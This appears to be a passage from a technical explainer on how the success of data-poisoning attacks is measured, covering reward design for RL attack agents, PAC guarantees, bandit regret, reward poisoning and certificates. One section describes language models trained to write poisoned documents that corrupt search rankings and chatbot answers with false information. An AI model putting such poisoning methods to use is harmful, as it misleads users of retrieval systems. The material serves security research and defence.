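The largest of 175 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.7. So if null attacks produce rewards that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 175 will appear to lower accuracy by about 13.5 points, or four test graphs, with no tampering. If every episode really lowered accuracy by 4 points, the best would appear to lower it by 17 or 18.

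Averaging doesn't remove every kind of luck, because all the episodes in a run share one clean network and its test score. If that network happened to get an extra test graph right, every reward in the run is 3.3 points too high. The agent also trains on these rewards, so what it learns about which training graphs matter may apply only to those 30 test graphs.

The simplest remedy, as with Koh and colleagues' search for the most harmful poison, is to test the chosen attack and the clean network on new graphs. Software generates the graphs in this dataset, so more can be made as needed. If accuracy is around 80%, detecting a 3.3-point drop with 80% power requires about 2,260 test graphs for each network, or fewer if both are tested on the same graphs.

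An experimenter can also repeat the entire search as a null attack, running the agent through all 175 episodes with the tampering switched off and recording the highest reward. This shows how high the best episode's reward can get from chance and extra training alone. If the best episode of a real search beats the best from 19 null searches, the result is significant at the 5% level. Each search takes 1,750 extra epochs of training, which is practical for a small network and 150 graphs.

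Luck may also explain one of the paper's findings about which graphs are vulnerable. Dineen and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts an episode's reward from the number of times the agent picked each training graph. It explained 85% of the variance, and star-shaped graphs appeared most often among the ten with the largest coefficients. But the regression had 150 coefficients and only 175 episodes, so even if the picks had no effect on the reward, it would explain 149/174 of the variance on average, or about 86%. The numerator is 149 because the picks in an episode always add up to the same total, which makes one of the counts redundant. This calculation assumes that they averaged each episode over the ten runs before fitting, as their description suggests. If they had fitted all 1,750 episodes separately, noise would explain only about 9% of the variance, and 85% would be strong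 evidence that the picks affected the reward.

### Four rewards for the same attack

Even with perfect measurements, the designer has to decide how to turn a series of accuracies into a reward. In an invented example, an attack tampers with four graphs. Accuracy starts at 0.80, falls to 0.70 after the first graph, then recovers to 0.76 as the network continues training. The threshold reward in the table gives 1 at the end if accuracy is at least 0.05 below its starting value, and the penalised reward subtracts 0.01 for each graph.

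| Graphs tampered with | Accuracy | Fall from the original | Fall since the previous step | Threshold | Fall since the previous step, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.08 | −0.02 | – | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.06 | −0.02 | – | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Total | | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 |

A slower attack might keep accuracy at 0.80 for two steps, then lower it to 0.78 and finally to 0.70. Its drops from the original accuracy add up to only 0.12, so an agent rewarded for that sum would prefer the fast attack, which leaves accuracy at 0.76. With any of the other three rewards, the agent would prefer the slow attack, which earns 0.10, 1 and 0.06 respectively.

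Adding up the fall in accuracy from its original value at every step favours early damage, because damage that persists counts again at each later step. With ten steps and 30 test graphs, one mistake that appears at the first step and persists adds 10/30 to the total, more than the 9/30 added by nine new mistakes at the last step. The algorithm in the appendix of Dineen and colleagues' paper works this way because it sets the comparison accuracy once, at the start of the episode, although the variable's name suggests the accuracy at the previous step.

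### Damage along the way and damage at the end

Favouring early damage isn't always wrong. If people use the model while it is still learning, they suffer from every bad version, including those that later recover. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, give each situation its own objective. Let f(w) be the harm done by the model w, for example its error rate. For a model that goes into use only after training, the attacker maximises

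f(w_T)

where w_T is the final model. For one in continual use, such as a tool that predicts share prices, the attacker maximises

f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_T)

The weekly spam filter belongs to the second kind, since a failure in March does harm even if the filter works again in April. In their experiments, attacks on the final model tended to be more severe, which makes sense because an attacker can concentrate the tampering where it most affects that model. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) uses the same two objectives but counts the running loss only on clean examples, so the learner's errors on poisoned examples don't count toward the attacker's success.

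A more general reward gives each moment its own weight. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, study attacks on learners that themselves use reinforcement learning. Their attacker minimises

λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λ_K L_K

where L is the attacker's loss after each round of learning and the weights λ express how much the attacker cares about that round. For an attacker who simply wants the learner to do badly, L is the reward the learner can expect to earn. Setting every weight but the last to zero gives an attack on the final policy, and equal weights give an attack on the whole course of learning.

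Sun and colleagues set all the weights to 1. However, their attacker can't see data that the learner has yet to collect, so in practice it chooses the tampering that does the most harm in the next round. They give an example where this backfires because the attacker steers the learner towards a less rewarding action that later leads to a much higher reward. By comparing their experiments with runs without poisoning, they found that random tampering sometimes helped the learner too.

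If only the end result matters, paying for each fall since the previous step is convenient. The agent gets feedback all the way through, yet the intermediate accuracies cancel:

(Q − Q₁) + (Q₁ − Q₂) + (Q₂ − Q₃) + (Q₃ − Q₄) = Q − Q₄

Li, Sun and Zheng (2022), in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, use this design against a model that many clients train together. Their reward is the rise in the shared model's loss between one opportunity to attack and the next:

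reward = loss at the next opportunity − loss now

The total is the final loss minus the initial loss, so maximising it is the same as maximising the final loss.

The cancellation requires every step to count equally. Many reinforcement-learning methods discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the fast attack in the table would earn about 0.051 instead of 0.04, because the recoveries come later and count for less. Li and colleagues avoid this by not discounting. They also state that the reward is non-negative, but their formula gives a negative reward when the loss falls. If an implementation replaced negative rewards with zero, the fast attack would earn 0.10, and an agent could earn more by letting the model recover and damaging it again.

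A reward that works well for training the attacker may still be a poor measure of its success. Suppose the shared model's loss starts at 2.3 and would fall to 0.3 without an attack, but falls only to 1.5 with one. If the attacker is rewarded for the change in loss, its total reward is 1.5 − 2.3 = −0.8, even though the attack left the loss 1.2 higher than it would have been. The negative total doesn't interfere with the agent's training, but an observer who counted only positive rewards as successes would wrongly record the attack as a failure.

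### When success is all or nothing

A threshold reward, which gives the agent 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, comes closest to an ordinary definition of success. It is hard to learn from, because the agent may fail hundreds of times before it learns anything about which actions help. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning*, reject such a reward because their attacks consist of many steps and the agent needs feedback before the end. They also want to lower accuracy over a whole network of accounts or documents, where success is a matter of degree.

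The attacker's objective is the number of nodes that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. An attacker who doesn't know the true labels uses the clean classifier's predictions instead, so the objective becomes the number of predictions that changed. If an attack changes 50 of 1,000 predictions, making 30 wrong answers right and 20 right answers wrong, the attacker counts 50 errors even though accuracy has risen by one percentage point.

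Recommender systems have a natural threshold, because an item either appears in a user's list or doesn't. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles*, train an agent to promote a chosen item. The attacker sets up some pretend users beforehand and checks what the system recommends to them:

reward = pretend users whose top-k list contains the item / all pretend users

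Averaging over many users turns a yes-or-no result into a graded one, so the agent can learn from partial success. But the reward doesn't match the paper's definition of promotion, which requires the item to reach users who didn't have it in their lists before. Suppose 10 of 50 pretend users saw the item before the attack and 15 see it afterward. The reward is 15/50, or 0.30, although the share of users who see the item has risen by only 0.10. If none of the original 10 lost the item, only 5 of the other 40 gained it.

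Fan and colleagues give this reward after each step and stop early once the item is sufficiently promoted. An agent that added up the rewards could therefore score lower by succeeding sooner. Reaching every pretend user at the third step might total 0.3 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.9, while staying just short of the goal at 0.9 for ten steps would total 9.

In Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, the reward and the goal are different quantities. The goal is the display rate, the share of target users whose lists include the promoted items. The reward is an estimate of how much the tampering raises those items' scores in a simulated recommender:

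reward = weighted average of the estimated changes in score

The estimate avoids retraining the recommender after each attempt, and it rewards progress that the display rate doesn't capture. An item that climbs from 500th place to 50th scores much higher, but nobody sees it if lists show only ten items. Zhang and colleagues therefore need to test the finished attack by its display rate, which they compare with that of a run with no attack.

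### Paying for restraint

None of these rewards discourages the agent from tampering as much as it is allowed to. Dineen and colleagues suggest, as future work, a reward that pays more for small alterations, which a person would be less likely to notice. The simplest version is

reward = fall in accuracy − c × amount of tampering

where c is the price of each alteration. This is the same trade-off as in Mei and Zhu's formula for attackers, with its separate term for effort. In the table, c is 0.01 and the fast attack earns 0.00. If the agent had stopped after the first graph, it would have earned 0.09. At a price above 0.10, even that graph would cost more than it gained.

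The penalty makes the reward harder to interpret. With a penalty of 0.01 per graph, a reward of 0.05 could come from a 6-point fall after tampering with one graph or a 15-point fall after tampering with ten. Sun, Huo and Huang instead set fixed limits on the number of rounds the attacker may tamper with and the size of the change in each round. Tampering within those limits does not reduce the reward, so the reward measures only the damage.

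Recent work has applied penalties and mixed rewards to language models that write poisoned text. These attacks target documents that a search system or chatbot consults, not training data, but scoring them raises a similar question. *VerTox* (2026) rewards a document for disturbing the search ranking and for containing false information, and penalizes it for merely repeating the search query. The penalty is meant to rule out an easy way of earning the rest of the reward, not to measure how much the attacker altered.

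*VerTox* trains the model by having it write a group of documents for the same query and scoring each one relative to the others, usually by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. A baseline shared by the whole group therefore doesn't affect the scores. But the best document in a group of failures can still get a good relative score. If four documents earn rewards of 0.03, 0.01, 0 and 0, the first is well above the average of 0.01, so the model learns to write more like it.

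Mixed rewards also need a common scale, or the component with the largest numbers dominates. *Confundo* (2026) records the lowest and highest value of each component in a warm-up phase, then rescales:

rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A text gets a rescaled value of 1 on a component if it matches the best score from the warm-up, even if that score was low. A score of 0.10 becomes 1 if warm-up scores ranged from 0 to 0.10, and a score of 0.90 becomes 1 if they ranged from 0 to 0.90. The reward in *Confundo* rose throughout training, which shows that the model learned to increase it, but the evidence that the attack improved comes from a separate comparison of how well the poisoned texts worked before and after training.

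## Learners that come with guarantees

An experimenter usually has to train a learner on clean data and measure the result to find out how well it does without an attack. For some learners, researchers can prove in advance a limit on how badly the learner can do on clean data. An attack on such a learner can count as successful if it makes the learner do worse than that limit.

### Probably approximately correct

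Researchers call the best-known guarantee of this kind probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. It has the form

P(error of the trained model > ε) ≤ δ

A model's error is the share of all future inputs that it gets wrong. The model is "approximately correct" if its error is at most ε, which here means the largest acceptable error, not the tolerance around Q. The learner's confidence, 1 − δ, is the minimum probability, over random draws of the training set, that its model will be approximately correct.

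Suppose a spam filter chooses among a million possible rules, one of which is always right, and picks any rule that fits all its training messages. A rule with an error above 5% fits n independent messages with probability below 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one such rule fits them all is below 1,000,000 × 0.95ⁿ. This bound drops below 1% at 360 messages, so with that many, the filter's error is 5% or less with 99% confidence.

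PAC confidence is a guarantee about the learner that holds before any data arrive. With 99% confidence, at least 99 of every 100 training sets will, on average, produce a good enough filter, but we can't tell from the theorem whether this week's training set is one of them. A measured 95% interval, by contrast, is calculated from test results and applies to one finished model.

### Removing the confidence

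Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, let an attacker tamper with the training set after the draw and before training. They define

confidence under attack = P(error of the model trained on the tampered data ≤ ε)

Without an attacker, this is the ordinary confidence, 1 − δ. They prove that an attacker can reduce it to γ or less by replacing at most

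√( n × ln(1/(δγ)) )

of the n training examples. With 10,000 examples, about 303 replacements, or 3%, can take the confidence from 99% to 1%. With a million examples it takes about 3,035, which is only 0.3%. A better guarantee barely helps. If the learner with 10,000 examples fails only once in a million training sets, the attacker needs about 429 replacements instead of 303. All the replacements have correct labels, so checking the labels would not expose them.

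Coin tosses illustrate why so few changes are enough. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, 4,883 heads or fewer come up about 1% of the time. About 99% of all sequences have at most 5,116 heads, so turning over 233 coins is enough to bring any of them into that 1%. Similarly, if 1% of training sets produce a poor model, nearly all the others are within a few hundred replacements of one that does.

The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the learner and the true labels and sees the whole training set before changing anything. In earlier attacks that Mahloujifar and colleagues describe, the attacker had to decide about each example without seeing the later ones, and the error rose only in proportion to the share of data changed. The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and that the learner is deterministic, meaning the same data always give the same model. The proof shows that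 harmful replacements exist but gives no practical way to find them.

The learner must also have some chance of failing on clean data. With 10,000 messages, the million-rule filter exceeds 5% error with probability below e⁻⁴⁹⁹. For a chance that small, the formula gives a budget of at least 2,244 replacements, or 22% of the data. The claim that roughly √n changes are enough, up to logarithmic factors, applies to learners whose chance of failure shrinks no faster than a power of n, such as 1/n².

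A large drop in confidence can also sound worse than it is, because the attacker only has to push the error above ε. If ε is 5%, the confidence could fall from 99% to 1% while the typical error rises from 4.9% to 5.1%, which is two more mistakes per 1,000 messages.

### The risk to a single target

The same argument applies to a single chosen input. Mahloujifar and colleagues start from the probability that a learner trained on fresh clean data gets that input wrong, a baseline that many single-target experiments lack. If that probability is 1%, the same number of replacements, 303 out of 10,000, can raise it to 99%.

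*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) extends this to a measure over all possible targets. Its targeted poisoning risk is the share of inputs that the learner gets wrong when the attacker, knowing the input, makes the most harmful changes the budget allows. Suppose a filter trained on clean data misclassifies 40 of 1,000 test messages, and for each of another 160, some set of 20 changes to the training set would make the filter misclassify that message. With a budget of 20 changes, the risk is 20%. Each message gets its own attack, so no single tampered dataset has to cause all 200 mistakes. The 40 original mistakes count too, so the attacker is responsible for only 16 of the 20 percentage points.

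Gao and colleagues prove that a PAC learnable problem remains learnable under these attacks as long as the attacker's budget grows more slowly than n. A budget of √n meets that condition, so the proof seems to contradict the earlier result, from a paper Mahmoody also co-wrote, that about √n changes can ruin a learner.

The results are compatible because Gao and colleagues can choose a learner that almost never fails on most inputs. It splits the training data into groups, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Suppose it splits a million examples into 10,000 groups of 100, and each model has a 90% chance of classifying a certain message correctly. Typically, about 9,000 models will get it right. An attacker who changes 1,000 examples (√n) can alter at most 1,000 votes, so at least about 8,000 models still get it right. On clean data, the probability that the majority misclassifies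 this message is below e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. For a probability that small, the formula of Mahloujifar and colleagues gives a budget of more than 70,000 changes.

This protection reduces accuracy, since a model trained on 100 examples is usually worse than one trained on a million. Another learner in the same paper wastes even more data. It trains on a small random sample and relies on the attacker not knowing which examples it will draw. In the proof, if the attacker changes 1,000 of a million examples, the learner trains on just 31, which keeps the chance of drawing any poisoned example to about 3%. If the attacker can change a fixed share of the data, however large the dataset, some problems become impossible to learn, even with linear classifiers.

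High accuracy on clean data doesn't imply low targeted risk. When Gao and colleagues attacked several standard learners, more accurate ones such as convolutional neural networks were often more vulnerable. The researchers suggest that an attacker can more easily cause an error on one particular input when a model fits its training data closely.

### Regret

PAC learning suits a learner that trains once. A bandit learner repeatedly chooses among several actions and learns from the reward for each choice. For example, a clinic might choose between two appointment reminders for each patient and record a reward of 1 if the patient comes and 0 otherwise. An attacker who can alter the attendance records can mislead the clinic about which reminder works better.

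The usual measure of such a learner is its regret over T rounds:

regret = T × mean reward of the best action − expected total reward

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, calculate regret from the true rewards, not the altered ones. The clinic loses when patients stay away, whatever its records show. Regret also has an unusual baseline, a learner that knew the best action from the start. Even an unattacked learner has some regret, because it has to try the worse action to find out that it is worse.

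Suppose the better reminder brings in 90% of patients and the other 50%. Each use of the worse one costs 0.4 patients on average. For a standard learner, a well-known bound on regret without an attack is, apart from a small constant,

8 × ln T / gap = 8 × ln(10,000) / 0.4 ≈ 184

over 10,000 rounds. That allows about 460 uses of the worse reminder. If an attacker makes the clinic use the worse one almost every time, regret is close to 10,000 × 0.4 = 4,000.

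Doubling the number of rounds, T, adds only about 14 to the bound on regret without an attack, but it doubles the regret of a clinic that nearly always sends the worse reminder. Rangi and colleagues report the convention that an attack succeeds only if regret grows at least linearly in T. An attack that triples the regret but leaves it growing logarithmically fails by this convention.

Rangi and colleagues credit the convention to two earlier papers, which set a stricter goal. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, count an attack as successful if the learner chooses the attacker's target action in all but a vanishing share of rounds, while the attacker tries to keep the total tampering small. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) sets the same goal and also requires that expected tampering grow no faster than log T, where T is the number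 of rounds. If an attack makes the clinic send the worse reminder 10% of the time, regret grows linearly, at 0.04 per round. Rangi and colleagues would count that attack as successful, but it fails the stricter goal because the clinic still sends the better reminder 90% of the time.

### How confidence bounds steer the learner

The standard learner in the example uses the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. In each round t it gives every action a score and chooses the highest:

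score = recorded average reward + √(2 ln t / N)

N is the number of times the learner has chosen that action. The square root is a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as the learner gathers evidence.

Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the clinic has sent the better reminder 960 times, with an average of 0.9, and the worse one 40 times, with an average of 0.5. The scores are 1.02 and 1.09, so it tries the worse reminder again in case the low average was bad luck. If it had sent them 940 and 60 times with the same averages, the scores would be 1.02 and 0.98, and it would choose the better one. Rangi and colleagues use a margin twice as wide, which by the same argument raises the bound on regret from about 184 to about 737.

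The rule that protects the learner from bad luck also lets an attacker succeed by falsifying few records. Rangi and colleagues analyse an attack that records a reward of 0 whenever the learner chooses anything but the target. In the example, the better reminder then seems to bring in nobody, and the clinic tries it only about 62 times in 10,000 rounds. The attacker has to falsify about 56 of those records, because 10% of those patients would have stayed away anyway. The clinic's regret is about 3,975. The number of falsified records grows only logarithmically with T, since the learner tries the better reminder less and less often.

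Rangi and colleagues also prove that UCB resists attacks whose total tampering grows more slowly than log T, because it never entirely stops trying any action. If a learner can check some rewards through a secure channel, it can keep its regret logarithmic with a number of checks proportional to log T, however much the attacker tampers with the other rewards.

### What a finite run can show

A growth rate describes what happens as T increases without limit, but every real run ends. Suppose a learner has a regret of 400 after 10,000 rounds. At that point, 0.04 × T, 4 × √T and 43 × ln T all give about 400. After a million rounds, they would give 40,000, 4,000 and about 600, and only the first, which grows linearly, counts as a successful attack. A clinic that closes after 10,000 patients has lost the same number of appointments under all three formulas.

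The theorems do not have to infer the growth rate from a run, because they prove it for a given attack and a class of learners. Some also give exact bounds for a finite number of rounds. Jun and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their attack on a version of UCB makes the learner choose the target in at least

T − (K − 1) × (2 + 9σ²/Δ₀² × ln T)

rounds, where K is the number of actions, σ measures how much the rewards vary and Δ₀ is a margin the attacker chooses. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and Δ₀ equal to σ, that is at least 9,915 rounds. A reader can judge this number without knowing anything about growth rates.

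Some theorems don't cover the clinic's 10,000 rounds. With two actions, the proof that UCB keeps trying every action applies only from about 12,900 rounds. One version of the result on UCB's resistance limits regret to roughly a constant times √T if total tampering is at most √(ln T). It applies only after about 166 million rounds, when the tampering limit is still only about 4.4, and the paper doesn't give the constant.

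An experimenter can also compare the attacked run with a control. In one simulation by Jun and colleagues, a learner chose the target action in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. In another, a UCB learner chose the target in all but 2 of ten million rounds under attack and in 156 without it. These differences are so large that the growth rate hardly matters.

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offer a test for a fixed number of training steps. They assume that an unattacked learner comes within ε of the best possible performance V* with probability at least 1 − p. They call an attack trivial if expected performance under attack is still at least

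(1 − p) × (V* − ε) + p × V_min

where V_min is the worst possible performance. If V* is 100, ε is 5, p is 0.1 and V_min is 0, the limit is 85.5. An attack that lowers performance from 98 to 88 is therefore trivial, although it did real damage. The bound on regret has the same weakness. If the clinic's regret would really have been 60, an attack could triple it to 180 without passing the guaranteed 184. A guarantee describes the worst that can happen on clean data, and the learner's usual performance may be much better.

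### When the setting rules out a cheap attack

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the growth-rate definition to reinforcement learning, where the learner's actions also affect which situations it meets next. The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. A setting is attackable if, for any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T, some attack makes the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, with a total attack cost that also grows more slowly than T.

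When rewards are linear in known features, there is an exact test for whether the attack can succeed. The attacker needs false rewards, also linear in the features, that make the target policy better than every alternative by a positive margin. These must match the true rewards wherever the learner follows the target policy, so that the attacker no longer has to change any rewards once the learner adopts it.

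Sometimes no such rewards exist. Suppose a shop chooses among discounts of 0%, 10% and 20%, and models profit as a straight line in the discount. The line's value at 10% is always the average of its values at 0% and 20%, so 10% can never beat both. If the attacker wants the shop to settle on 10%, any attack that tampers little with the rewards will fail against some learners of this kind, including some with no special defence. It fails because of how the shop models its choices. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found that the test also predicted which simulated control tasks were easier to attack, after they approximated those tasks as linear. They give no guarantee for the original tasks.

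### A price for every step off the target

The growth-rate definition sorts attacks into successes and failures. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, instead give each attack a cost, which the attacker tries to make as small as possible:

cost = average per step of ( size of the change to the reward + λ if the learner leaves the target policy )

The attacker chooses λ, the weight on each step off the target. In the clinic example, the attack falsifies about 56 records, each by 1, and the clinic departs from the target about 62 times. With λ = 1, the attacker's penalty is (56 + 62)/10,000, or about 0.012. If the attacker does nothing, the clinic sends the better reminder at least about 9,540 times and the penalty is about 0.954, so the attack is clearly worthwhile.

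With λ = 0.001, the attacker's loss is about 0.0056 with the attack and less than 0.001 without it. The attacker would do better to leave the records alone, even though the attack causes linear regret and succeeds by the convention. The two losses are equal when λ is about 0.006. Unlike a growth rate, this loss can be computed exactly from any finite run, but it is only as meaningful as the chosen λ.

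The cost doesn't include the clinic's loss. If the two reminders worked almost equally well, an attacker could achieve a low cost while causing almost no regret. By contrast, rewards based on lost test accuracy depend on the damage, regardless of which model the learner ends up with.

Rakhsha and colleagues average the attack cost over a series of learners that face the same task one after another. Their attacker knows nothing about the task at first, and uses random rewards to make the early learners explore it. The cost is high for those learners because the attacker changes their rewards without steering them towards the target. The average over the whole series shows whether control of later learners offsets this high initial cost, which the last learner's success rate alone would not show.

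### Certificates

A certificate is a proven limit on what any attacker within a given budget can achieve. An experiment shows only what one attack achieved, and a stronger attack might do more.

The majority vote of Gao and colleagues provides a guarantee for each prediction. If 9,000 models label a message as spam and 1,000 as legitimate, 3,999 changes to the training data leave at least 5,001 votes for spam, so the filter can report "spam" with a certified number of 3,999. This certifies only that the prediction won't change, and it remains valid even if the message is legitimate and the filter is wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore also define certified correctness, the share of inputs for which the prediction is right and the certified number is at least the attacker's budget.

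Most earlier certificates assume that the attacker tampers once, before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) certifies learners that update after every new data point, against an attacker who watches each update and adapts. Each data point has a fixed chance of being poisoned, and the attacker chooses the poisoned points from a permitted set. The attacker tries to maximize the long-run average loss.

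Their method uses a function λ of the model's current state, unrelated to the price λ above. Think of λ as damage in store, which will cause losses later. The certificate is a number c such that, in every state and for every permitted poisoned point,

current loss + expected λ after the update − current λ ≤ c

Adding this up over T steps cancels the intermediate values of λ, so the total expected loss is at most cT plus the difference between the first value of λ and the expected last value. If λ is bounded, that difference divided by T goes to zero as T grows, so the long-run average expected loss is at most c.

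A small example shows the method at work. A learner keeps a running estimate θ, which it updates to 0.99θ plus 0.01 times the new data point. Honest points are all 0, poisoned ones lie between −1 and 1, and 5% of points are poisoned. The loss is |θ|, the distance from the true value. Take λ = 100|θ|. After an update, its expected value is at most 99|θ| + 0.05, so

|θ| + 99|θ| + 0.05 − 100|θ| = 0.05

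The average error can't exceed 0.05, however the attacker adapts. An attacker who always sends 1 reaches exactly 0.05 in the long run, so no better certificate is possible here.

Certificates are rarely exact in practice. Bose and colleagues computed them for linear classifiers on pairs of classes from three image collections, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. The strongest of three simple attacks they ran always caused a loss below the certificate. The loss from the worst possible attack lies between these two values. If a defender can tolerate a loss above the certificate, every attack within the budget fails. If the defender's limit is below the certificate but above the loss from the best known attack, nobody knows whether an attack can succeed.

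The classifier uses hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every wrong answer, so a certificate of 0.3 also limits the average error rate to 30%. The certificate is an absolute measure, so a learner that does badly even without an attack can't have a good one. Bose and colleagues chose the learner's settings by minimising its clean loss plus a multiple of the certificate. They tuned these settings on other pairs of classes, such as the digits 4 and 9, before testing them on 1 and 7, because a learner that trains as data arrive has no access to its data in advance.

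The certificates are workable only for linear classifiers and for estimating averages, and neural networks are left to future work. They limit only the long-run average, so the model can still do much worse for some periods. They also assume that every data point is equally likely to be poisoned, so they don't cover an attacker who chooses the timing, such as a group of spammers who submit a month's worth of false reports in one night.
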